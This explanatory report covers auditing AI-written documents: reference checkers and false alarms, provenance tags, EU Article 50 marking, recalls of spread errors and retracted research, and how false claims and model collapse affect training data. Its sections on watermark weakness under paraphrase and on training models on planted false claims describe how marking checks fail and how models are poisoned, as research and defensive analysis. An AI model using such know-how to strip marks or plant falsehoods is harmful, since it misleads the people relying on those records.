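Better software would have avoided many of İlter's false alarms, but even a good checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. In 100,000 references with a fabrication rate of 0.14%, it would produce these results:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
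| Fabricated references | 140 | 126 |
| Real references | 99,860 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,125 |

Only 126 of the 1,125 flags, or about 11%, are correct. An auditor who treated the share of flagged references as the fabrication rate would report 1.1%, eight times the true rate.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few fabrications. If the checker caught every fabrication, 12% of its flags would be correct, compared with 56% if its false alarms were cut to 0.1% of real references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports an accuracy of 97.2% for a tool called CiteAudit. If that figure applied equally to real and fabricated references, fewer than 5% of CiteAudit's flags would be correct at this fabrication rate.

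Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 hand-checked references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references had problems, including wrong authors, wrong venues and invented works. The last column below shows each tool's results extrapolated to a collection in which only 0.14% of references have problems.

| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right | Flags right at 0.14% |
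|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 0.3% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 0.3% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 0.3% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 0.1% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 0.3% |

HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the faulty ones. The test was small, and these documents may have been unusually hard to read, so the last column is probably too pessimistic for ordinary papers. The software that Xu and colleagues used flagged only about one reference in 870, and 29% of its flags were correct.

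Checking false alarms can cost far more than the scan itself. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, report that scanning one conference's papers cost about four cents per paper. At a 1% false-alarm rate, papers with 50 references each would produce one false flag for every two papers. If settling each flag takes $8 worth of a person's time, that adds $4 per paper, a hundred times the cost of the scan.

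An auditor who knows the checker's error rates can correct the estimate without settling every flag:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, (1.125% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) recovers the 0.14% error rate. But a small mistake in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate substantially. If the auditor assumed 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.25%, and at 1.1% it would be 0.03%. Zhao and colleagues made a similar correction by subtracting the share of references that were unmatched before ChatGPT. When errors are this rare, hand-checking a random sample of the flags is safer than relying on a false-alarm rate measured on other documents.

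### What a sample of claims misses

Sampling the claims in a document store cannot reveal what the store leaves out. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with unpaid bills that a company never recorded. Under the PCAOB standard, they should sample from somewhere the missing items would appear, such as payments made after the accounts closed. An auditor of a document store could list important studies, court rulings or incidents from an outside source, draw some at random and check whether the relevant reports mention them.

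A claim-by-claim audit also doesn't detect a slanted synthesis, in which every sentence is accurate but the selection or comparison misleads. An auditor could have confirmed many individual statements in the muscle disease papers that Greenberg studied without noticing that the papers left out the contrary experiments. AI-written reviews seem prone to this weakness. *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026) describes an AI system for writing scientific surveys. The paper's manual analysis found that the most frequent problems were in research insights and comparisons between papers, while summaries of individual studies were more reliable. It also recorded 12 cases of missing key references. One remedy is to treat each main conclusion as a separate unit, and ask a specialist to answer the same question from the sources before reading the report's answer.

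A random sample will also usually miss rare errors with large consequences. If five of a store's 100,000 claims could cause a disaster, a sample of 300 has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. A sample of 10,000 would still miss all five more often than not. Weighting the sample towards dangerous claims helps only if someone has already recognised which ones they are, in which case the institution should check them all.

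## Recording where claims came from and recalling the wrong ones

If an auditor finds a wrong claim in a document, correcting it there doesn't correct any copies. To find those, the institution must know where the claim came from and which documents repeated it. Institutions often don't know this, as with the errors that Deloitte's two Australian documents shared. A *provenance tag* is a record, attached to a document or a claim, of where it came from, what produced it and who checked it.

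### Tags on documents and on claims

Suppose an AI system writes a staffing note for a city's transport department. One of its 120 claims is that bus drivers took an average of 14 sick days in 2025. The department could tag the whole note, or it could tag each claim:

| | Tag on the note | Tag on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Personnel report for 2025 | Personnel report, page 12: "Drivers missed an average of 14 days, including 5 days of training" |
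| Written by | Name and version of the AI model, 3 March 2026 | The same |
| Checked by | A. Moreno, 5 March 2026 | Nobody |
| Used in | Budget briefing | Budget briefing, page 4, total days lost |

Moreno had compared the note's ten main figures with their sources, but the number of sick days was not among them. The document tag is accurate, but a reader would assume that Moreno's review covered that number. The claim tag shows that it didn't. It also quotes the passage, so any reader can see in seconds that drivers took nine sick days, not 14.

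Recording the model and date helps when one model has given the same error to several writers independently. No citations connect their documents, but the department could still search for everything that model drafted. The entry on checking should name both things that the checker compared. Someone who compares the budget briefing with the staffing note will find that they agree perfectly, but this doesn't show whether what they say about sick days is true. The list of later uses matters little until somebody finds an error, when a recall depends on it.

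Tagging 120 claims by hand, at a minute each and $60 an hour, would cost $120. An AI system could fill in most of the fields as it writes, since the source passages are already in its input, but someone would have to check a sample to see whether the passages support the claims. It would be cheaper to tag every document as a whole and tag individual claims only if they are figures or support decisions.

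### Tools for recording origin

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for such records. It has three basic elements. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a report, a data set or a single sentence. An activity is something that uses or produces entities, such as drafting or checking. An agent is the person, organization or program responsible. Standard relations connect these elements, so a record could link the sick-day claim to page 12 as its source and to a drafting session, which is linked in turn to a model.

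Software can follow these links backward to a claim's sources or forward to everything built on it. But PROV is only a format, so anyone with access to the record can enter a check that never took place, and the entry will look like any other.

Content credentials make a record harder to change. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The signer's software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it together with the record using a secret key. A reader's software can then confirm whose key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the contents are true. Valid credentials on Deloitte's July report would have proved only that the report already cited the invented Crawford book when Deloitte signed it.

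A statistical watermark hides the mark in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a widely studied method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before choosing each token, the model uses the preceding one to divide its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, in a way that looks random, and makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Somebody who knows the rule can later rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and G of the text's T tokens are green, the test statistic is

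z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.5, an ordinary passage of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens. A count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2, and fewer than one ordinary passage in 50,000 would score that high. If a paraphrase destroys the signal in 60% of the tokens, the expected count drops to 112, which about one ordinary passage in 20 would reach.

Short texts are just as difficult. A 20-token claim with the same proportion of green would have 13 green tokens, and an unwatermarked sentence of that length has at least that many 13% of the time. A watermark can therefore help to tag a document but is nearly useless for tagging a single claim. It also marks wording rather than content, so a model's false figure loses the watermark when a person retypes it in a new sentence.

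### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output, in machine-readable form, as generated or manipulated by AI. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for systems placed on the market from that day on, and 2 December 2026 as the deadline for providers of older systems. Both dates have passed. However, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, nobody has to retroactively label content generated before 2 August, so document stores will contain unmarked AI text for years.

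Article 50(4) requires organizations that use these systems to tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* limits this duty to text published without human review or editorial control. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, says that text counts as "published" only if it is accessible to an indefinite and relatively large number of readers, so internal documents may not be covered.

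Most internal documents should still carry the provider's invisible mark. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* reports that the draft guidelines exempted internal output from marking only if it was strictly technical and confined to a restricted group of professionals. The Commission adopted the final guidelines on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

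The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with Article 50. The law firm Freshfields reports that the code requires signed and time-stamped metadata, and a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The code states that text watermarks may be less reliable, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. Providers may also log their output so that they can recognise it later. Another law firm, PLMJ, considers logging more suitable than fingerprinting for text, but says that neither is enough on its own to comply with Article 50.

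Haber criticises the Act for focusing on institutions and generally overlooking individual professionals who use consumer tools such as ChatGPT. This is only partly right, because the provider must mark the output no matter who asked for it. But most office documents lack the visible label that a colleague would notice, and the Act offers no remedy once an error has spread.

| Tool | What it can establish | How it commonly fails |
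|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | How the record keeper described a claim's history | False or missing entries |
| C2PA credentials | Whose key signed a file, and that nobody has changed it since | Somebody copies the text into a new file |
| Text watermark | That a particular model probably produced the wording | Short or paraphrased passages |
| Article 50 marks | That an AI system generated or altered the content | Older text, and any loss of metadata or watermark |

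All four record where a sentence came from but not whether it is true. They give correct and invented sentences from an AI system the same mark, and they leave a person's mistakes unmarked.

### A claim is no better checked than its weakest input

Checks on later documents can make an old error look more reliable. An *inheritance rule* prevents this by treating a derived claim as no better checked than its weakest input. Suppose the department gives a claim a status of 0 if nobody has checked it, 1 if only software has, and 2 if a person has compared it with its original source. If claim y depends on claims x₁ to xₖ, its status is

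s(y) = min[s(x₁), …, s(xₖ), s(step)]

where s(step) is the status of the calculation or reasoning that joins the inputs. The sick-day figure then passes through three documents like this:

| Document | Claim | What a person checked | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing note | Each driver took 14 sick days | Nothing | 0 |
| Budget briefing | The city's 310 drivers lost 4,340 days to sickness | The number of drivers, the multiplication | 0 |
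| Council paper | Sickness costs $1.3 million a year | The cost of $300 a day, the multiplication | 0 |

By the third document, staff have made four checks, and everything they checked was right. But with nine sick days instead of 14, the drivers lost 2,790 days at a cost of $837,000, so the council paper's figure is more than 50% too high. Without the rule, the council paper would probably have carried a tag naming two careful reviewers.

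A later check can raise the status in two ways. Someone can check the weak input, correct it if necessary and recalculate what depends on it. Or they can check the final claim against a separate original source, such as payroll records of all sick pay, in which case the staffing note no longer matters. The formula assumes that the claim needs every input. If either of two truly independent sources is enough, the better-checked one should set the status.

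A high status does not show how likely a claim is to be accurate. If a conclusion depends on ten inputs, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong even after a check, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%.

### How tags get lost or misread

Pasting a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email loses the signature. Warnings can be lost even when records move between professional databases. In a comment on Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, a reader described downloading the citations of 47 retracted papers in bulk from Web of Science. The papers' web pages had clear notices, but in the bulk file the word "retracted" appeared only in the field for the type of article, and the reader's reference software gave no alert. A warning in the sentence next to the claim is more likely to survive copying and the splitting of documents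 into passages for retrieval.

Many authors never disclose that they used AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, found that only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any use of AI. The rate among authors who used AI must be higher than 0.1%, since some authors had nothing to disclose, but the same study found widespread signs of AI-assisted writing. Disclosure matters most when nobody has checked the AI text, but authors are least likely to disclose it then because admitting it invites questions. Haber gives the example of an article that *PLOS ONE* retracted after finding 18 unverifiable references, probably from ChatGPT.

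Readers may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody has checked the text. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In an experiment with 5,271 people, participants who saw warnings on some of the false headlines rated those headlines as less accurate than a comparison group did, but rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate.

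In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines had warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one. The rise disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, since people could then see that nobody had checked the unmarked ones.

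Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) did not find the effect in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, a similar experiment in which "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags left belief in untagged headlines unchanged. People also may not read an internal report the way they read headlines from strangers. Still, it is reasonable to infer that an unflagged claim is more likely to be true, though how much more likely depends on the share of claims checked, which readers seldom know. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong and a check flags 60% of the errors it covers. If staff checked every claim, 2.1% of the unflagged ones are wrong. If they checked only a tenth, 4.7% are. An explicit "not checked" tag takes almost no effort to add and distinguishes unchecked claims from those that passed a check.

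### The recall procedure

Once somebody reports a wrong claim, a recall has five steps:

1. *Find the error.* Compare the claim with its original source and write down the correct version.
2. *Trace its descendants.* List the documents that used the claim, then the documents that used those.
3. *Correct or flag each one.* Recalculate whatever depends on the claim, and flag any document that has to wait.
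4. *Notify the users.* Tell the owners and known readers of each document what changed.
5. *Reopen decisions.* Ask the people who relied on the claim whether they would decide the same way now.

In the transport department, tracing the claim leads from the staffing note to the budget briefing and the council paper. If the council approved a health program because sickness seemed to cost $1.3 million a year, it would have to decide whether the program is still worth paying for when sickness costs $837,000.

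The correction should start where the error first appeared, since the models in Liu's experiment restored deleted details from other items in their input. The wrong page should stay in the store, with the correction beside the claim, so that people who hold an old copy can find out what was corrected.

Searching the text is a poor substitute for recorded links. A search for "14 sick days" would miss a paraphrase such as "nearly three working weeks" and the council paper, which contains neither the number nor the staffing note's title.

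Gaps in the record also compound along a chain. If staff record each link with probability v, they can trace a document g steps from the error with probability v^g. For an error with a reproduction number R of 0.8, which reaches four later documents on average, they can expect to trace Rv/(1 − Rv) of them. That is only 1.8 of the four if they record 80% of links, and 3.2 if they record 95%. A tagging system with occasional gaps may therefore be adequate for looking up sources but still fail in a recall.

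### How far retracted research has spread

Scientific retraction is a public, closely studied form of recall. A journal withdraws a paper and posts a notice, and free databases list the paper as retracted.

The study that follows the chain furthest is *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, published by Xu, Fan and colleagues in *The BMJ* in 2025. They started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled the results of these trials with those of others. The reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses (the calculations that combine trials). The researchers repeated 3,902 of these without the retracted trials.

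After allowing for related results, Xu and colleagues estimated that removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of meta-analyses, changed whether it was statistically significant in 16.0%, and changed its size by more than half in 15.7%. The conclusions of 68 reviews changed substantially, and 157 clinical guidelines or similar documents had used evidence from those reviews.

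The paper summarises this as one retracted trial contaminating three reviews, each of which contaminates about three guidelines. Both averages leave out the cases where nothing spread. Only 312 of the 1,330 trials entered any of these meta-analyses, and the guideline search covered only the 68 reviews with badly distorted results. Dividing the 157 guidelines by those 68 reviews gives 2.3 per review, although the average could be higher if some guidelines used several of the reviews. Most retracted trials did not spread and a minority spread widely, so a recall team should first find out whether the source it is recalling has spread.

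The paper also does not show that any guideline's recommendation would have been different. But it probably misses some affected guidelines, because it excluded those in other languages and those that cited a retracted trial directly.

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate scientific articles and sell authorship of them. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, found that 299 of 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences (0.15%) used at least one retracted paper-mill article as evidence. This is a minimum, because they searched only for 10,409 articles that journals had already retracted. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite estimates that as many as 400,000 papers from the past two decades closely resemble known paper-mill articles.

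The 299 reviews cited these articles 385 times, and 124 of the citations (32%) appeared after the article had been retracted. Not all of these were careless, since many months can pass between a review's literature search and its publication, and only 13 of the 124 appeared more than 500 days after the retraction. Checking a retraction database just before publication would have caught most of the 124.

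It would not have helped with the other 261 citations, which were made before the retraction. The *BMJ* study found a similar split, with 38% of reviews published after the earliest retraction among their trials and the rest before it. Careful checking by authors could therefore prevent roughly a third of these inherited errors at most. Fixing the rest requires somebody to go back and correct reviews that were properly sourced when they were written.

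### Why notices correct so little

Mo and colleagues cite a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested whether contacting authors directly would help. They sent up to three emails about each of 86 reviews and guidelines that had cited any of 27 retracted trials. The findings of about half of these publications would probably change without the trials. The researchers received replies about 44 of the 86, but a year later only nine publications had a correction. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies (62% compared with 40%) but no more corrections. Copying in the journal's editor made no difference to either.

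A much larger trial tested whether notices prevent new citations. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided about 16,000 retracted papers into two groups and sent nearly 247,000 emails to authors who had cited papers in one group. Over the following year, new citations did not differ significantly between the groups.

Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81% had not known about any of the retractions before the emails. But the emails went to people who had already cited the papers, and most new citations may come from people who never received one. It is better to warn people when they open or cite a document, which a document store can do by showing the flag with the search result.

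Marking a paper as retracted does not always stop later work from citing it either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* includes a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. OpenAlex, a free index of research, listed 397 of them and correctly marked 392 as retracted. Even so, 212 were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had very few of these late citations, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210. In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, 462 of 515 retracted papers were cited after retraction, a higher share, but that count seems to include citations from the first year.

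Some citations of papers that had already been retracted could be harmless if they mention the retraction, but only 5.4% of the passages citing them in PubMed Central do, according to research cited in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

Delay makes these problems worse. Retraction Watch's article on black marks covers a preprint by Studd, Avenell and two colleagues about 172 trial reports by one nutrition researcher. The four had warned the journals about all of them in 2019. When editors issued notices, they did so an average of five years after publication. Citations of papers with and without notices peaked at around four to five years. The notices had little visible effect, perhaps because most of the copying was already under way. Jodi Schneider, who studies retractions at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that results for one author's papers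 apply generally.

Wikipedia is a useful comparison because anyone can correct a page immediately. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterward without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.7 years before somebody removed them or added a visible warning.

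Repair was faster where a program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation, and slower for papers with many academic citations. The study only shows associations, so the bot may not have caused the difference. But the pattern suggests that repair depends more on somebody noticing the problem and treating it as their job than on having permission to edit.

An institution has an advantage over a journal here because it can assign that job and can edit or withdraw every page in its own store. Its internal recalls should do better than 5% if it recorded the links. It cannot edit or withdraw copies that clients, other agencies or AI training datasets already hold.

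### Deciding what to reopen

Some decisions can stand even after a source behind them is withdrawn. In the *BMJ* study, removing the retracted trials changed neither the direction nor the statistical significance of the result in about four-fifths of meta-analyses. Results from meta-analyses of ten studies were much more likely to change direction than results from those of 20 or more. A recall team with limited time should therefore start with decisions that relied on few sources, where one bad source has the most influence.

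Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine significant impact* offers a model for this step, a procedure for judging whether a retraction matters to one of Cochrane's medical reviews. The guidance describes these reviews as generally protected against trials that journals have already retracted but vulnerable to later retractions. Even a respected producer of reviews needs such a procedure, since 687 of the 4,095 affected meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues found came from Cochrane reviews.

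Government decisions are harder to revisit. One of the reviews that Tang and Cai examined cited at least five paper-mill articles. In January 2023, the US government cited that review in a rule that added uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Tang and Cai did not assess whether the fabricated articles affected the review's conclusions or the rule. To find out, officials would have to reassess the review without those articles, then decide whether the remaining evidence still justified the rule. They would only need to correct the citation if it did, but otherwise they would have to reconsider coverage that patients may already depend on.

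## Effects on the training data of future models

Documents that AI developers have collected as training data can affect later models in two ways, even after a recall. A model can learn a false claim from them and repeat it. Models that train repeatedly on generated text can also lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call *model collapse*. Either problem can occur without the other, although people often confuse them. For example, a collapsing model can lose rare facts even if its training data never contained a false claim.

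### From a filed report to a model's answer

An error takes five steps to get from a report into a model's answers:

1. Somebody publishes the report on the web, or adds it to the documents on which an organization fine-tunes (further trains) a model of its own.
2. A web crawler or the organization's staff collect the report.
3. Software filters the collection, usually to remove spam, duplicates and badly written text.
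4. The model trains on what is left, by learning to predict the text.
5. A user asks about the subject, and the model repeats the error.

Deleting the report can stop a search system from retrieving it, but has no effect on a model that has already trained on it.

Much of the web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Common Crawl became one of the most important sources of training data after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from its archive and estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites, those with the most links from other important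 sites, and 27.5% on the least central. It was also lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites.

These figures don't show how much of the text is wrong. A developer that favours official sites would collect less AI text, but could still pick up a report like Deloitte's, which an Australian government department published.

Filters do little to keep a fluent report with a wrong figure out of training data, because they mostly judge the surface of a text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps them in a maze of machine-made nonsense. The researchers searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made by filtering Common Crawl, for 36 maze pages that the crawler had captured. Only one had got through, and the language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. A fluent report has none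 of the oddities that led to most of the maze pages being filtered out. In another test, a filtering process for code kept 93.6% of the output of a tool called Poison Fountain, although about two-thirds of the audited output had defects.

### How a model learns a false claim

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false claims and tracked the effects. One experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

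The researchers trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up less than 2% of the training text. The researchers then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The model wrongly described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text.

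Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. In a follow-up experiment with specially written passages, the model learned the false story even when the passages gave the right number. When the passages reported 24 "arrests for arson", the model asserted arson arrests in 58% of its answers. Searching the model's answers for the original wrong figure would therefore miss many of the errors. Liu's models kept specific details when they rewrote articles that were in front of them, but this model often lost the number while keeping the false story.

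Another experiment tested whether a model that has learned a false fact acts on it. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital to the true one at least 95.8% of the time. They then used each model in a guessing game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted its answers. The rule picked the false capital in only 3% to 21% of games. But it also picked cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one more often, and accuracy fell by up to 26 percentage points compared with models trained on true statements. Testing a model with direct questions can therefore overstate how often a learned error will decide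 an outcome and miss other errors caused by the false training data.

Large training datasets usually contain both right and wrong versions of a claim. Krestnikov (2026) reproduced this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct ones. When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed the same false rule, it assigned the correct ones just under 50%, no more than it assigned the wrong ones. Results were similar for models with up to three billion parameters.

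The model's preference then depended on how common the false rule was. When 60% of the solutions followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% this rose to 90%. Models did prefer the truth over one other kind of consistent error, and these models are far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the result suggests that scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training, while copied ones do not because they are wrong in the same way each time. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medicine. Models seemed more likely to support a dubious health claim if more of the relevant documents in their training data supported it, though this is only a correlation.

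### Corrections that never reach the training data

Some errors stay in training data even after an official body has corrected them. Earlier sections used counts of old errors on web pages and of citations to retracted papers from *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, an October 2026 study by Sébastien Gracia. Gracia also examined specialised training datasets and tested what models answer. He preregistered the study, writing down the questions and methods for each step before running it.

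The European Union corrects its laws by publishing a separate notice, called a corrigendum, and leaves the original unchanged. Gracia searched for 2,082 corrected passages in EurlexResources, a dataset for training legal models, and found that 1,989 (95.5%) still contained the error. The dataset stores laws as first published and seems to include no corrigenda, so this figure mostly reflects one decision about what to collect. In a random sample of 100 of these errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the law. For example, the French text of one directive sets a minimum of one year instead of two for keeping certain records.

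Gracia estimates that peS2o, a large collection of research papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals have since retracted. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Not all of these papers contain false results, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication.

Gracia tested what five models had learned by asking them 59 questions about serious corrections in EU law, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 gave neither the published error nor the correction, and only one said that the model didn't know. The other 127 gave one of the two versions, and 57 of those (45%) gave the error, which is close to what guessing would produce.

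Gracia then showed the models both passages and asked which one applied:

| Information given with the two passages | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| Name of the law and location of the passage | 53.4% |
| The same, plus dates and the label "original text" or "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. With labels, they chose the corrected text at least 99% of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so only 65% of the time. The labels made the test easy because they identified the correction. A search system could supply the same labels, so the result is directly useful for retrieval, but it doesn't show what labels would do in training data.

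The study also doesn't show that the datasets caused the wrong answers. Gracia expected a model trained on legal text that included EurlexResources to favour the errors more than the general model it was built from. The legal model favoured them in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Caution is also warranted because an AI model, Claude, did the reading and judging, and the only human reviewer was a law student who checked selected examples. Gracia reports that six of the study's quality controls failed. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool and knowledge tools for businesses, and has filed patent applications. The count for EurlexResources is still easy to believe, because a dataset without corrigenda could hardly contain the corrections. An invented figure in an AI-written report usually has no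 official correction that a developer could add.

### Vegetative electron microscopy

Researchers can rarely trace an error from a document into a model, because a wrong date or figure could have come from many places. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is an exception, because the phrase means nothing and authors had no reason to use it. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in one column beside "electron microscopy" in the other.

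Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" back to two papers from the 1950s in which scanning software had joined text from adjacent columns. The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. The publisher Elsevier first defended the term in one of its journals, then issued a correction.

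Snoswell and colleagues gave models extracts from the original papers and had them continue the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

This is good evidence that models learned the error and that it persisted across several generations. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before the phrase became more common, so a few early occurrences may have been enough for it to learn the error. But the extracts came from papers connected with the error, so they were more likely to trigger it than an ordinary question would be. The experiment also doesn't show that AI put the phrase into the later papers, whose authors could have copied it or made the same translation error.

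### A faulty citation at NeurIPS

A fabricated citation in a paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference may have come from a language model trained on an earlier paper containing the same error. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero had found in papers accepted there. One was to a nonexistent 2022 article on depth estimation, "Neuralrgb-d", attributed to Z. Zhu and others. The first version of a preprint by Beltran and colleagues had included the same false citation, which they corrected in later versions. Ansari infers that a language model learned the citation from the preprint and reproduced it for the NeurIPS authors, and calls this "contamination inheritance".

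Because the two citations match, they are probably connected, but not necessarily through training. An author could have copied the reference from the preprint, or an AI tool could have found the preprint by searching the web. Similar models could also have generated the same false reference for two authors, as seems to have happened with many versions of the Williamson reference. The timing makes training less likely. Ansari describes the preprint as a 2022 version, but its identifier dates it to December 2024, a year before the conference. A developer would have had to collect the first version, train a model on it and release that model before the NeurIPS authors finished their paper.

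Even if Ansari is right, one citation out of 100 can't show how often models inherit false references, and nobody has checked how many of the other 99 had appeared somewhere before.

### Model collapse

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Shumailov and colleagues described how models that train on the output of earlier models can collapse. A model first loses information about rare cases, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

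Chance alone can produce the early stage. Suppose one in 1,000 documents mentions an obscure fact, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new ones, each with a one in 1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them will, and a model trained only on those documents could not recover the fact. After five such rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 73%. No document has stated anything false, but a model asked about that subject may now give no answer or invent one.

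Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions rest on an unrealistic assumption from early studies, that each model's output replaces all existing data. On the web, generated text accumulates alongside human text. They report that errors grow without limit if data is replaced, but usually not if it accumulates.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each "model" only estimates an average from a batch of n measurements with variance σ², then generates a new batch around that estimate. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds an error with variance σ²/n, and after t rounds the total is tσ²/n. If the batches accumulate, the new batch makes up only 1/t of the data in round t, so it adds only 1/t² as much. The total is then

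(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds about 1.64σ²/n. After ten rounds, the results are:

| Data used by the tenth model | Expected squared error (first model = 1) |
|---|---|
| Only the ninth model's output | 10 |
| The original data and all nine generated batches | 1.55 |
| Ten batches of real data | 0.10 |

Accumulating data across model generations prevents runaway error, but the tenth model is still worse than the first and much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the same drawback in more realistic models.

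Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any loss of accuracy to error that grows forever. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong" collapse when as little as 0.1% of the training data is synthetic. In that result, adding more data stops improving the model, which is a much milder failure than the model becoming useless.

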